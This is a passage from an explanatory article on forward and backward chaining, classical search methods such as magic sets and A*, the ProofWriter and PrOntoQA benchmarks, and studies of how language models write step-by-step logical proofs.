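# Forward chaining and goal-directed search in language model reasoning

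## Two directions for deriving a conclusion

Forward chaining and backward chaining are two procedures for finding out whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies rules until the conclusion appears. Backward chaining starts from the conclusion, asks what would establish it, and works down to the facts. Both are standard tools of automated theorem proving, a branch of artificial intelligence that goes back to the 1950s. The programming language Prolog chains backward from a query, for instance, while a database system chains forward when it computes a stored view of its tables, as McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) note in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*

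Language models now solve problems of this kind in ordinary English, and they usually write out intermediate steps before the answer. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classed such step-by-step text as forward reasoning and called backward reasoning a neglected alternative. But the order in which a model writes its steps is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, and much of the research on the subject aims to find better evidence.

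### Facts, rules and goals

A *fact*, or axiom, is a statement that the solver may take as true from the start. A *rule* has the form "if these premises hold, then this conclusion holds". A problem's facts and rules make up its *theory*, and its *goal* is the statement to prove or disprove. This section needs only one principle of inference, modus ponens, which lets the solver add a rule's conclusion to the statements it takes as true when all the rule's premises hold. For example, the solver can derive "Fae is a carnivore" from "Fae is a cat" and "all cats are carnivores". A *proof* is a series of such steps that leads from facts to the goal.

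An online textbook chapter, artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses*, gives both procedures for theories of this simple kind. Forward chaining, also known as bottom-up reasoning, maintains a set of established statements:

1. Put the facts into the set.
2. Find a rule whose premises are all in the set and whose conclusion is not, and add the conclusion.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new, then check whether the goal is in the set. (A common variant stops as soon as the goal appears.)

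Backward chaining, or top-down reasoning, maintains a set of statements that still need proof. At the start it contains only the goal:

1. Pick a statement from the set.
2. If the statement is a fact, strike it off. Otherwise find a rule that concludes it and put the rule's premises in its place. Each of these premises is now a *subgoal*, a statement that would, if proved, help to establish the goal.
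3. Repeat until the set is empty, at which point the goal has a proof. If no fact or rule supplies the statement, the attempt fails, and the solver goes back to a point where it could have picked a different rule.

In a backward search, a rule with two premises produces two subgoals, and the solver must prove both. When two rules have the same conclusion, the solver only needs one of them to succeed. Picking the wrong one leads to a dead end.

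### One problem worked both ways

The nouns in the following problem are nonsense words, which researchers use so that a model cannot fall back on what it knows about the world. The only fact is that Max is a wumpus, and the goal is "Max is dull". There are six rules:

1. Wumpuses are vumpuses.
2. Wumpuses are zumpuses.
3. Vumpuses are tumpuses.
4. Zumpuses are rompuses.
5. Tumpuses are dull.
6. Lorpuses are dull.

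Suppose the forward solver goes down the list from the top and the backward solver unluckily tries rule 6 before rule 5.

| Step | Forward chaining derives | Backward chaining visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max is a vumpus (rule 1) | Max is a lorpus? (rule 6) Dead end |
| 2 | Max is a zumpus (rule 2) | Max is a tumpus? (rule 5) |
| 3 | Max is a tumpus (rule 3) | Max is a vumpus? (rule 3) |
| 4 | Max is a rompus (rule 4) | Max is a wumpus? (rule 1) A fact |
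| 5 | Max is dull (rule 5) | |

Forward chaining derives five conclusions, of which the proof uses three: that Max is a vumpus, a tumpus and dull. Backward chaining doesn't derive the other two, which are true statements about zumpuses and rompuses. It visits at most four subgoals, or three if it tries rule 5 first. The extra subgoal would imply the conclusion but can't be proved. Which procedure does more unnecessary work depends on how the theory's rules are structured.

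### Three things "direction" can mean

Once the backward search has succeeded, the solver holds rules 5, 3 and 1, in that order. It can then reverse them and write, "Max is a wumpus, wumpuses are vumpuses, so Max is a vumpus, so Max is a tumpus, so Max is dull." In general, according to the textbook chapter, the rules from a top-down derivation can be run bottom-up to infer the query, and a bottom-up proof can be turned into a top-down one. The *written order* of a proof, meaning the order in which its steps appear in the text, can therefore differ from the order in which the solver computed them, and a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell which search produced it.

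A proof can also be written starting from the goal when the system found the conclusion by forward chaining. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) trained a language model to produce proofs in a compact notation that puts the goal and the last rule first and the facts at the end. One version of the system forward chains, one rule application at a time, until nothing new follows. It then looks for the question among the results and assembles a proof.

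People also use "backward" to suggest that the goal guides the search, which is a third, separate matter. The forward solver in the table didn't use the goal to choose its steps, but forward chaining can. In a technique called magic sets, which McGinness and Baumgartner describe, a backward pass first picks out the facts and rules that could be relevant to the query, and forward chaining then uses only those. For Max, the backward pass would keep rules 1, 3, 5 and 6, and the forward pass would derive exactly the three conclusions that the proof needs. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) work with A* search, which chains forward but takes up statements in an order that depends on their estimated distance from the goal.

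A search is *goal-directed* if the goal influences which step comes next, whether the search starts from the facts or from the goal. Backward chaining is always goal-directed, although the goal alone was not enough to choose between rule 5 and rule 6.

A short proof written from facts to goal could therefore have been produced in several ways. The solver may have searched backward and reversed the result. It may have chained forward with the goal as a guide, or chained forward blindly and been lucky, or removed unnecessary steps before writing. Unnecessary steps that remain in the text are more informative. *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's written steps with the shortest proof to count the unnecessary ones. For the full forward run in the table, the count would be two out of five. A high count suggests that the goal guided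 the search only weakly, but a count of zero is consistent with all the possibilities above.

### How a language model writes a proof

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes how the model takes in the prompt and all the tokens produced so far, then scores every token in its vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities and randomly picks the next token according to them. It repeats these steps until it produces a token that marks the end.

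A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. One way to elicit it is to show the model examples. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) put eight solved problems before each test question, each with its reasoning written out from the facts to the goal. A model that imitates these examples will also write from facts to goal, even if it might otherwise have used a different order. The written steps can help the model reach the answer because each becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. For example, once the model has written "Max is a tumpus", it needs to apply only one rule to derive "Max is dull".

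Still, the written order only loosely constrains the computation. In these problems the goal is part of the prompt, so the model has processed it before it starts writing its reasoning. It also computes each token through many layers, whose intermediate results never appear in the text. A model could in principle find the rule about tumpuses, trace it back to wumpuses, and only then write "Max is a vumpus", which is the same sentence it would write if it had just picked the first applicable rule.

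There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces its answer. Tafjord and colleagues built a second version of their system that writes its answer before the proof, so the answer cannot depend on the written proof. They call such a proof "a post hoc generated string of symbols" that may not match the steps the model would actually take.

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) found a similar gap in much stronger models. They made some goals unprovable by altering one necessary fact. On the deepest problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 goals unprovable but named the missing fact in only 34 cases. In another 21 it named facts that were provable. OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, so some of the mismatch could come from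 the summarising. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, named the right fact in only 11% of 91 cases. These results show that a stated reason may have little to do with the answer, but not whether the hidden computation ran forward, backward or in neither direction.

### ProofWriter and PrOntoQA

This research often uses two collections of test problems. One is ProofWriter, which shares its name with Tafjord and colleagues' system and builds on an earlier collection called RuleTaker. Each problem consists of a theory in simple template English and a question. In one example, the facts include that Charlie is blue and big. The rules include that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that anyone big and young is quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet. The last rule has two premises, so a backward solver has to prove both that Charlie is big, which is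 a fact, and that Charlie is young, which takes two more steps.

The *depth* of a conclusion is the number of rule applications on the longest path from a fact to it. "Charlie is quiet" has depth 3, and a question that repeats a fact has depth 0. Tafjord and colleagues built five sets of about 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. In one variant, every statement without a proof counts as false, while another allows a third answer, "Unknown".

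PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, is a program that generates new problems. It builds a small hierarchy of concepts, some of them with properties, picks a starting concept for a named individual, and moves up the hierarchy for a set number of steps, or *hops*. The Max problem would count as three hops. Each problem has exactly one proof, with one rule application per hop. Saparov and He used problems with 1, 3 and 5 hops. The concepts can be fictional, like wumpuses, or real ones in true or false relations ("all mammals are cats"). The program can present the sentences of the theory in the order of the proof or in reverse. Saparov and He call these orders "bottom-up" and "top-down", but the terms do not refer to the direction in which a model reasons.

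*Distractors* are statements in a problem that its proof does not need. A distractor whose premises the solver can prove, such as "wumpuses are zumpuses", leads forward chaining to derive useless conclusions. A distractor that concludes the goal from something unprovable, such as "lorpuses are dull", leads backward chaining to a dead end. ProofWriter theories allow forward chaining to derive many useless conclusions, because a theory in the deepest set implies about ten statements on average and up to 21, while each question asks about one.

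Saparov and He added a distractor sentence to PrOntoQA because, without it, InstructGPT, the model they tested, got the true-or-false label right almost perfectly and could do so just by checking whether the queried property occurred in the text. The distractor gives the opposite property to an unrelated concept. In Max's case, it could be "lorpuses are not dull". A backward solver that has to decide between "dull" and "not dull" can still waste time on this sentence.

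*Label accuracy* is the share of problems with the right final answer. Guessing between two possible labels scores about 50%, and McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) note in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* that a model may know enough about the world to guess well without reasoning. *Proof accuracy* is the share of answers whose whole chain of steps is valid. The two can differ widely. When Tafjord and colleagues trained the answer-first version of their system on problems up to depth 3 and tested it at depth 5, 72.9% of its answers were right but only 27.4% of its proofs were valid.

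Researchers also differ in how strictly they score a proof. On ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues required an exact match with a reference proof. Saparov and He used several standards for PrOntoQA. Under the more lenient ones, a model can skip a step, for example by going straight from "wumpus" to "tumpus", and it can take a detour as long as some path of acceptable steps reaches the goal. Because a detour such as "Max is a zumpus" doesn't lower the score, even perfect proof accuracy doesn't show that the goal guided the steps.

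Both collections pose shallow questions by current standards. McGinness and Baumgartner found that by June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA problems of one to three hops with distractors. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested problems up to depth 22 in which each statement is the conclusion of at most one rule, so a backward solver never has to choose between rules. A Prolog interpreter solves the largest in half a second. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models they tested, fell to 67% label accuracy at depth 20, and most of the others were near chance beyond depth 10. Deeper problems are also longer, up to about 62,000 tokens, and length explains part of the decline. But when the researchers kept the theory fixed and varied only the depth of the question, the average accuracy of four open models still dropped from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth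 10.

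## How each direction corresponds to a search algorithm

The Max problem can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each statement about Max and an arrow for each rule, pointing from the rule's premise to its conclusion. Every rule has a single premise, so a proof of "Max is dull" is a path from wumpus (the fact) through vumpus and tumpus to dull (the goal). Forward chaining follows the arrows from the fact, and backward chaining follows them in reverse from the goal. The conclusion follows from the theory exactly when such a path exists, and computer scientists have many algorithms for finding paths.

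### Rules with several premises

The Charlie problem doesn't fit this picture because its last rule, that anyone big and young is quiet, has two premises, and an arrow has only one starting point. The rules that blue people are kind and that kind people are young could each be an arrow.

One solution is a *hypergraph*, whose edges can start from several nodes at once. The last rule becomes a single edge from the pair "big" and "young" to "quiet". Opedal and colleagues, in their work on A* search, define a proof as a sequence of such edges that ends at the goal, in which every premise is either a fact or the conclusion of an earlier edge. This representation suits a forward solver, which can use an edge only after establishing all the nodes it starts from.

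An *AND-OR graph* suits a backward solver better. Felzenszwalb and McAllester (2011), in *The Generalized A\* Architecture*, build one with a node for each statement and each rule. Edges lead from a statement to the rules that conclude it, and from a rule to its premises. A statement is an OR node because one of its rules is enough to prove it. A rule is an AND node because the solver has to prove all its premises. A proof contains one rule below each statement and all the premises below each rule. It is a tree with the goal at the top and facts at the bottom, which Brachman and Levesque (2005) call a goal tree.

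The two graphs contain the same information, but a wrong choice has different consequences in each. A forward solver never has to take back a statement, because anything it derives is true whether or not the proof needs it. A backward solver that picks the wrong rule has to discard the resulting subgoals.

### Forward chaining in rounds

Forward chaining has a compact mathematical definition. Let *I* be a set of established statements. The *fixpoint operator* T adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all in *I*:

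T(*I*) = *I* ∪ {*c* : some rule has the conclusion *c* and all its premises in *I*}

The solver starts with the facts and applies T repeatedly until the set stops changing. In the Max problem, the first round adds "vumpus" and "zumpus", the second adds "tumpus" and "rompus", and the third adds "dull". A fourth round adds nothing, so the set is a *fixed point* of T. It is the least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the facts and that T leaves unchanged.

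Forward chaining in rounds is breadth-first search, which visits everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. Round *n* adds exactly the statements whose shallowest proof has depth *n*. The same is true when rules have several premises. Charlie is big from the start, but "quiet" also requires "young", which appears in round 2, so "quiet" appears only in round 3. A solver that applied one rule at a time in some other order would reach the same final set, though not level by level.

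The final set contains exactly the statements that follow from the theory, by an argument given on artint.info. Every statement in the set follows because each step applies modus ponens. For the converse, consider a world in which the statements in the set are true and all others are false. A rule could fail in this world only if its premises were in the set and its conclusion was not, but then the solver could still apply the rule and would not have finished. So all the rules hold, and any statement outside the set is false in a world where the whole theory is true, which means that it doesn't follow from the theory. A forward solver that has finished can therefore report with certainty that a goal outside the set has no proof.

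### Backward chaining with backtracking

The simplest way to program backward chaining is as a recursive procedure, which proves the premises of a rule by calling itself on each of them.

Logicians know the inference method behind this procedure as *SLD resolution*. The letters stand for selecting an atom (a simple statement), using a linear strategy, on definite clauses (facts and rules of the present kind). For Charlie, the method produces this series of subgoal lists:

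1. quiet
2. big, young
3. young
4. kind
5. blue
6. (empty)

The solver works on the leftmost subgoal at each step.

The solver chooses which subgoal to work on and which rule to apply to it. It has to prove every subgoal eventually, so their order affects the amount of work but can't make it miss a proof. artint.info recommends starting with the subgoal most likely to fail, because a failure there makes work on the others unnecessary. The choice of rule is riskier, as the detour through lorpuses in the Max problem showed. Prolog searches depth-first. It tries the rules in the order the programmer wrote them, follows each as far as it leads, and returns to the most recent choice after a failure. A backward solver could also explore the possible lists of subgoals breadth-first, so the direction of a search doesn't determine whether it is depth-first or breadth-first.

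Depth-first backward search can run forever on a tiny theory. In an example from artint.info, the only fact is *c*, and the rules are that *a* implies *g*, *b* implies *a*, *c* implies *g*, and *a* implies *b*. To prove *g*, the solver tries *a*, then *b*, then *a* again, and so on, never reaching the rule that would prove *g* from *c* in one step. A forward solver derives *g* from *c* and stops. The usual remedy is to track the subgoals on the current branch and abandon the branch when one repeats. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes this check in a backward-chaining program that calls a language model for each step.

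Repeated subgoals can waste a lot of time even without a loop. Suppose a theory has 20 layers. In each layer, a statement *s* follows from *a* and *b* together, and *a* and *b* each follow from the *s* of the layer below. To prove the top statement, a simple backward solver proves the *s* below it twice, the next one four times, and the fact at the bottom 2^20 = 1,048,576 times, even though the theory contains only 61 statements. *Memoisation* avoids this repetition by storing the result for each subgoal and looking it up the next time. A forward solver doesn't need memoisation because it never adds a statement twice.

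Stored results need some care if the solver limits the depth of its search, as the program by Kazemi and colleagues does. A proof found with a limit of three steps is still valid with a limit of five. If the search fails with a limit of three, it will also fail with any lower limit, but it might succeed with a limit of five.

In principle, the two directions can prove the same statements. Apt and van Emden, in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, characterised the successful runs of SLD resolution by least fixed points, the same sets that forward chaining computes. Apart from the danger of loops, the choice between them therefore depends on how much work each requires.

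### What each direction costs

The amount of work a search takes depends largely on the *branching factor*, the number of possible next steps at a point in the search. With single-premise rules, a forward solver's branching factor is the number of rules that have the current statement as their premise, and a backward solver's is the number that have it as their conclusion. These two numbers may be very different in the same theory.

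When the rules form a binary tree of depth 10, each statement above the bottom level implies two others. If the starting fact is at the root and the goal is one of the 1,024 leaves, a forward solver that ignores the goal may visit all 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 nodes. If it goes level by level and the goal is equally likely to be any leaf, it visits about 1,536 on average. A backward solver needs 10 steps, because only one rule concludes each statement.

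Reversing all the arrows puts the only fact at a leaf and the goal at the root. The forward solver then needs 10 steps, and the backward solver may visit 2,047 nodes. A strict taxonomy has this shape. Each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family, so a solver that knows an animal's species can quickly work up to "animal". It would have to consider every family, genus and species if it worked down from "animal".

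*Search Refinements*, another part of the artint.info textbook, recommends searching in the direction with the smaller branching factor. This often favours backward search. A University of Texas lecture page, *Forward vs. Backward Search*, explains that the goal usually fills in many of a rule's variables. If the goal is "Fae is a carnivore", a backward solver using the rule that all cats are carnivores produces only the subgoal "Fae is a cat", while a forward solver might apply the rule to every cat in the theory.

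Goals can also be too vague to help. Felzenszwalb and McAllester give the example of finding long, smooth curves in an image. A simple backward solver would start by considering every pair of distant pixels as possible endpoints, which is hundreds of billions of pairs in a million-pixel image. A forward solver would start by joining neighbouring pixels, and the number of those pairs is only proportional to the number of pixels.

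If both branching factors are large, the solver can search from both ends at once. With a branching factor of 2 in each direction and a goal 10 steps away, a breadth-first search from one end takes about 2^10 = 1,024 steps, while two searches that meet in the middle take about 2 × 2^5 = 64. The solver has to store at least one of the search frontiers to recognise the meeting point, and the two searches have to meet. Two depth-first searches would probably miss each other, according to *Search Refinements*, whereas two breadth-first searches are certain to meet if a path exists. Rules with several premises make meeting harder, because the forward search then has to reach every open subgoal on at least one backward list, not just one subgoal.

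### When forward chaining explodes

Kazemi and colleagues write that forward search "suffers from a combinatorial explosion of the search space", and they cite the classical literature in support of backward chaining. In the binary tree, the work does grow exponentially with the depth of the proof, since each extra level doubles the number of nodes. But it grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, which has 2,046 rules for a tree of 2,047 statements.

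This is true of all theories whose rules have any number of premises, one conclusion and no variables. Such rules are Horn clauses, and Garg's *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* presents the classical forward-chaining method for them. William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984 that the method can run in linear time, so a program that uses it can easily handle ProofWriter's small theories. The method gives each rule a counter for its unestablished premises. When the solver processes a new statement, it subtracts one from the counter of each rule that has the statement as a premise. When a counter reaches zero, the solver adds the rule's conclusion to the queue of statements to process. Each premise of each rule causes at most one subtraction, so the Charlie problem takes four.

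Variables are one cause of real explosions. The rule "if Z is a parent of X and Y is an ancestor of Z, then Y is an ancestor of X" has three variables, so with 1,000 people there are a billion ways to fill them in. Opedal and colleagues cite a result by Moshe Vardi that, for a fixed set of rules without functions, the work still grows only polynomially with the number of facts. But rules with more variables can raise the exponent.

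Forward chaining may never finish when rules can build new objects without limit. Brachman and Levesque use the example of joining two lists. The base case is that joining the empty list to any list leaves that list unchanged. The rule is that adding an element to the front of the first list adds the same element to the front of the result. To join [a, b] and [c], a backward solver removes *a*, then *b*, and reaches the base case. A forward solver would keep deriving results for longer and longer lists.

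Kowalski (1974), in *Logic for Problem Solving*, found a similar problem in planning for robots. A planner needs a rule that whatever was true before an action is still true afterwards, unless the action changes it. A forward solver uses this rule to copy facts into every new state of the world. With five possible actions, six moves lead to as many as 5^6 = 15,625 states, and the solver has to copy nearly every fact into each of them. To check one fact after a given sequence of six actions, a backward solver traces it back through at most six states. Kowalski identified the copying with the "frame problem", which many researchers had considered a limitation of logic itself. He still thought effective problem-solving combines both directions.

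The explosion that Kazemi and colleagues describe comes from choosing premises. In their example, a theory has seven facts about Anne, including that she is cold, kind, green and round, and five rules about who is white. Each rule has two conditions. A forward program that asks a language model to select two facts and a rule at once has 21 × 5 = 105 combinations to choose from, and only three of them prove that Anne is white. (Kazemi and colleagues mention only one, but the rules for kind, green people and for big, green people also work.) The number of combinations rises steeply with more facts and more premises per rule. The theory also grows slowly with each inference. One that starts with 20 statements has 24 by the time the program makes its fifth inference.

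A program that used counters would avoid these 105 combinations by going through the facts once and finding the rules whose conditions all hold. On problems this small, the explosion therefore comes from how the solver selects premises, not from searching forward. A forward solver may still derive conclusions that the proof doesn't need, but magic sets and A* search reduce this waste by using the goal.

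### Magic sets

*Magic Sets and Other Strange Ways to Implement Logic Programs* (1986) presented magic sets as a way to answer database queries. The technique rewrites the rules for forward chaining, so a database can still use its efficient methods for combining large tables.

Alviano, Leone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing magic sets with an application to ontological reasoning*, illustrate it with a query for all of Mario's ancestors. The original theory has two rules. A person's parents are ancestors, and so are the ancestors of a person's parents. In plain English, the rewritten theory is as follows:

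1. Mario is relevant.
2. If a person is relevant, so are that person's parents.
3. If a person is relevant, that person's parents are ancestors of the person.
4. If a person is relevant, the ancestors of that person's parents are ancestors of the person.

Statements 1 and 2 work backward, spreading relevance from the query to the facts that could answer it. Statements 3 and 4 are the original rules with an extra condition.

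Suppose a database records that Mario's parents are Anna and Bruno, that Anna's mother is Carla, that Dario's mother is Elena, and that Elena's father is Fabio. Plain forward chaining derives seven ancestor relations, three of them in Dario's family. The rewritten theory derives only the four in Mario's family, but it also has to mark four people as relevant, so it saves no work in such a small database. In a register of millions of people, nearly all the ancestor relations would be irrelevant to Mario, and the rewritten theory would avoid deriving them.

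The marking works backward from the query, but the solver can carry it out by forward chaining, as the second rule shows. The computation closely resembles a backward search. According to the lecture slides *SLDMagic*, each relevance mark corresponds to a subgoal that SLD resolution would select, and each ordinary derived fact corresponds to an intermediate result it would prove. *Goal-Driven Query Answering over First- and Second-Order Dependencies with Equality* (2024) likewise describes magic sets as a simulation of SLD resolution. Because the forward solver stores every result, it avoids the loops and repeated subgoals of a simple Prolog search.

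The rewriting gives the same answers as the original theory, but it doesn't always save time. Alviano and colleagues point out that it can make rules depend on each other in a circle when the original rules did not, which may slow the solver down. The goal also fails to narrow the search if a rule for one individual has a premise about any individual whatsoever, because everyone then becomes relevant and the extra conditions exclude nothing. McGinness and Baumgartner have tried the technique in prompts that ask language models to reason backward and then forward.

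### A* search

Magic sets separate relevant statements from irrelevant ones, but they don't rank the relevant ones. A* does. It was originally an algorithm for finding the shortest path in a graph, and Felzenszwalb and McAllester extended it to rules with several premises. It keeps a queue of derived statements and always takes up the one with the lowest priority value:

*f* = *w* + *h*

Here *w* is the cost of deriving the statement from the facts, and *h* is an estimate of the additional cost of getting from there to the goal. Opedal and colleagues measure cost by depth. A fact costs 0, and a conclusion costs 1 more than its most expensive premise. The algorithm runs as follows:

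1. Put the facts in the queue.
2. Remove the statement with the lowest *f*. If it is the goal, stop.
3. Apply every rule for which this statement supplies the last missing premise, and put the conclusions in the queue with their own values of *f*.
4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, the goal has no proof.

If the estimate is always zero, the solver processes statements in order of their cost so far, whatever the goal is. In an ordinary graph, this is Dijkstra's algorithm from 1959, which Donald Knuth extended in 1977 to rules with several premises. When every rule adds one step, as here, the order is the same as in breadth-first search. At the opposite extreme, the estimate is always exact. The table compares the two estimates for the Max problem, with an infinite cost for statements that cannot lead to the goal.

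| Statement | Cost so far | True cost to go | *f* with zero estimate | *f* with perfect estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max is a wumpus | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Max is a vumpus | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Max is a zumpus | 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Max is a tumpus | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Max is a rompus | 2 | infinite | 2 | infinite |
| Max is dull | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The solver processes all six statements with the zero estimate, but only the four on the path with the perfect one. It still derives "Max is a zumpus", because it applies both rules about wumpuses when it processes "Max is a wumpus". But "Max is a zumpus" stays in the queue, so the solver never derives "Max is a rompus". Even with a perfect estimate, the record of a search can include an unnecessary step, unless the solver immediately discards conclusions that can't lead to the goal.

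Most estimates are somewhere in between. An estimate is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true cost to go. If the estimate for "Max is a tumpus" were 10 instead of 1, the solver would put this statement off and might accept a longer proof it found first. In an ordinary graph, admissibility prevents this. When rules have several premises, the search relies on a somewhat stronger condition, *consistency*, under which *f* never falls from a premise to a conclusion. The first proof the solver finds is then a shortest one. Opedal and colleagues add that, given a consistent estimate, no algorithm with the same information can prove the goal while processing fewer statements. A bad estimate can lead to a longer proof or a less efficient search, but if the theory is finite, the solver will still find a proof eventually.

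When a rule has several premises, the cost to go can exceed the number of rules between a fact and the goal. "Charlie is big" is one rule away from "Charlie is quiet", but its true cost to go is 3, because the rule also requires "Charlie is young", which has a depth of 2. An estimate of 1 would be admissible but not very informative.

One way to get an admissible estimate is to solve a simpler version of the problem. Felzenszwalb and McAllester give the example of a Rubik's cube. The number of moves needed to place the corner pieces can't be higher than the number needed to solve the whole cube, and it is much easier to work out.

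A perfect estimate is also possible in a small graph. *Search Refinements* describes how to compute the exact cost to go for every node by working backward from the goal. For the Max problem, though, this backward computation would already find the proof, making the forward search redundant. The method is useful when many searches share a goal, because the solver can reuse the table of costs. Opedal and colleagues trained language models on records of A* searches.

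Backward search can use estimates too. A related algorithm, AO*, starts at the goal of an AND-OR graph and repeatedly breaks subgoals down. Felzenszwalb and McAllester explain that AO* estimates the cost of deriving a subgoal from the facts, whereas A* estimates the cost of getting from a derived statement to the goal. With an estimate like AO*'s, the backward solver in the Max problem could have avoided "Max is a lorpus", which no fact supports.

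## What models write when no strategy is prescribed

Each of these algorithms works through a theory in a characteristic order, which researchers can compare with the steps a language model writes when nobody tells it how to search. Saparov and He made this comparison in 2022 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3. The model is long outdated, but their method of judging individual steps is still useful because it separates the ability to make valid deductions from the ability to choose helpful ones.

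### Judging each step

PrOntoQA's sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate them back into logic. Saparov and He translated every sentence of a chain of thought this way and checked whether it followed from the theory and the sentences before it. A step is *strictly valid* if modus ponens is enough to derive it, and *broadly valid* if it needs an additional principle. For example, the step from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" to "cats are mammals" is broadly valid, since it combines two rules without mentioning any individual. Saparov and He also recorded whether each step applied one rule or several at once.

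A step can be valid but unnecessary for the proof. Suppose the model has derived that Fae is a carnivore, and the goal is "Fae is not herbivorous". One rule is that carnivores are not herbivorous, and another is that carnivores are mammals. "Fae is a mammal" follows from the second rule, but the proof doesn't need it. Saparov and He call a step *misleading* if its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not.

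On five-hop problems with nonsense words, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. But when the theory's sentences appeared in the reverse of the proof's order, only 54.5% of its complete proofs were correct, even under the most lenient standard. Saparov and He found that the first departure from the correct proof in failed attempts was usually a misleading step that was otherwise correct. In smaller models of the same family, it was more often an invalid or skipped step. The larger model was therefore better at making deductions but still had trouble choosing which ones to make.

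### A forward walk with little backtracking

Saparov and He print a failed proof in which InstructGPT chose the wrong rule. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The correct proof goes from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, and then uses the rule that dumpuses are not hot. InstructGPT correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, but then used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. It went on to derive that Alex is a numpus and could go no further, because the theory has no rules about numpuses.

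InstructGPT made up the rule that numpuses are jompuses. A depth-first solver would instead have gone back to "dumpus" and tried the other rule. From "jompus", InstructGPT followed genuine rules back to its starting point, "Alex is a zumpus". It then concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

This resembles a forward, depth-first search because each step builds on the latest conclusion. A breadth-first solver would have written down everything that follows directly from "dumpus" before using "vumpus". But depth-first search also needs a reliable way to backtrack from dead ends, and InstructGPT lacked one. It sometimes returned to the correct path after a misleading step, but this became less likely the longer it had been off that path.

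The correct steps in Alex's proof are not strong evidence of planning either. In these problems, each concept has at most one concept directly above it, so a solver that always moved up would have produced the first four steps without using the goal. Only the last step, where the solver has to stop moving up and use a property, depends on the goal.

We can infer less from the forward direction, because the eight examples in the prompt all ran forward. They also never contained a wrong turn, which might have discouraged the model from backtracking. Saparov and He tested this by replacing the examples with records of depth-first searches that ran into dead ends and recovered. On 100 five-hop problems, 55% of the proofs were correct, practically the same as before. They also sampled 40 chains of thought per problem and selected the most probable one, which gave 56%. In one example from the paper,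 the model assigned a higher probability to wrong chains than to a correct one, so a more thorough search for probable text would not have found the proof.

### Surface cues far from the goal

If a model doesn't search ahead, something else must determine which step it takes. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, tested whether superficial features of the text do. They used arithmetic problems such as this one: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy to Walter to Judy. The statement about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it shares the name "Judy" with the question.

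The researchers tested Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 13B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, giving each model four examples of shortest solutions. They first added one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. PaLM 2 used an ordinary irrelevant sentence in 18.4% of its solutions, but used one that shared a name with the question in 57.9%. For GPT-4, the rates were 21.1% and 35.5%. The effect was less consistent on artificial problems like Judy's, where GPT-4 almost never used the irrelevant sentence and GPT-3.5 used it slightly less often when the names matched.

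In their main experiment, Aoki and colleagues measured how this attraction changes as the model approaches the goal. They built five-step problems, supplied the correct solution up to a certain point, and let the model continue. The model could choose between two sentences that both mentioned the person from the previous step. One led towards the answer, and the other was a dead end with a superficial attraction, such as containing a name similar to the one in the question or appearing at the start of the problem. Because the earlier steps were always correct, a model's own mistakes could not influence its later choices.

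The further the model was from the goal, the more often it chose the dead end, typically more than half the time. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can only take a limited number of future steps into account. The *lookahead* of a choice is the number of steps a solver must search ahead to tell which option leads to the goal. With one or two steps left, a model could work back from Judy to Walter and identify the sentence it needs, but four steps might be too many, and the model could then choose a sentence because it contains a familiar name.

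This would mean that the models' search was goal-directed, but only at short range. However, the models might have chosen better near the goal because they had more of a pattern to continue. All the problems had the same length, so a model that was closer to the goal had also seen more of the correct solution. Problems of different lengths could separate the two effects. The trend is also based on only three of the five steps, because the researchers excluded the first and the last. The last step, for example, is too easy because the right sentence shares a name with the question.

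### The order of the premises

A rule's place in the list can also affect whether a model uses it. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models the same logic problems with the rules in different orders. Their prompts contained no worked examples, so they didn't show the model whether to reason forward from the facts or backward from the goal. The prompts only asked the model to indicate whether each step used a fact or a rule.

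Each problem had a conclusion that followed from the theory, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. The proofs required between 4 and 12 rules, each with one to three premises. Chen and colleagues generated 200 problems for each length. They combined five orders with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules to make 15 versions of each problem, for a total of 27,000.

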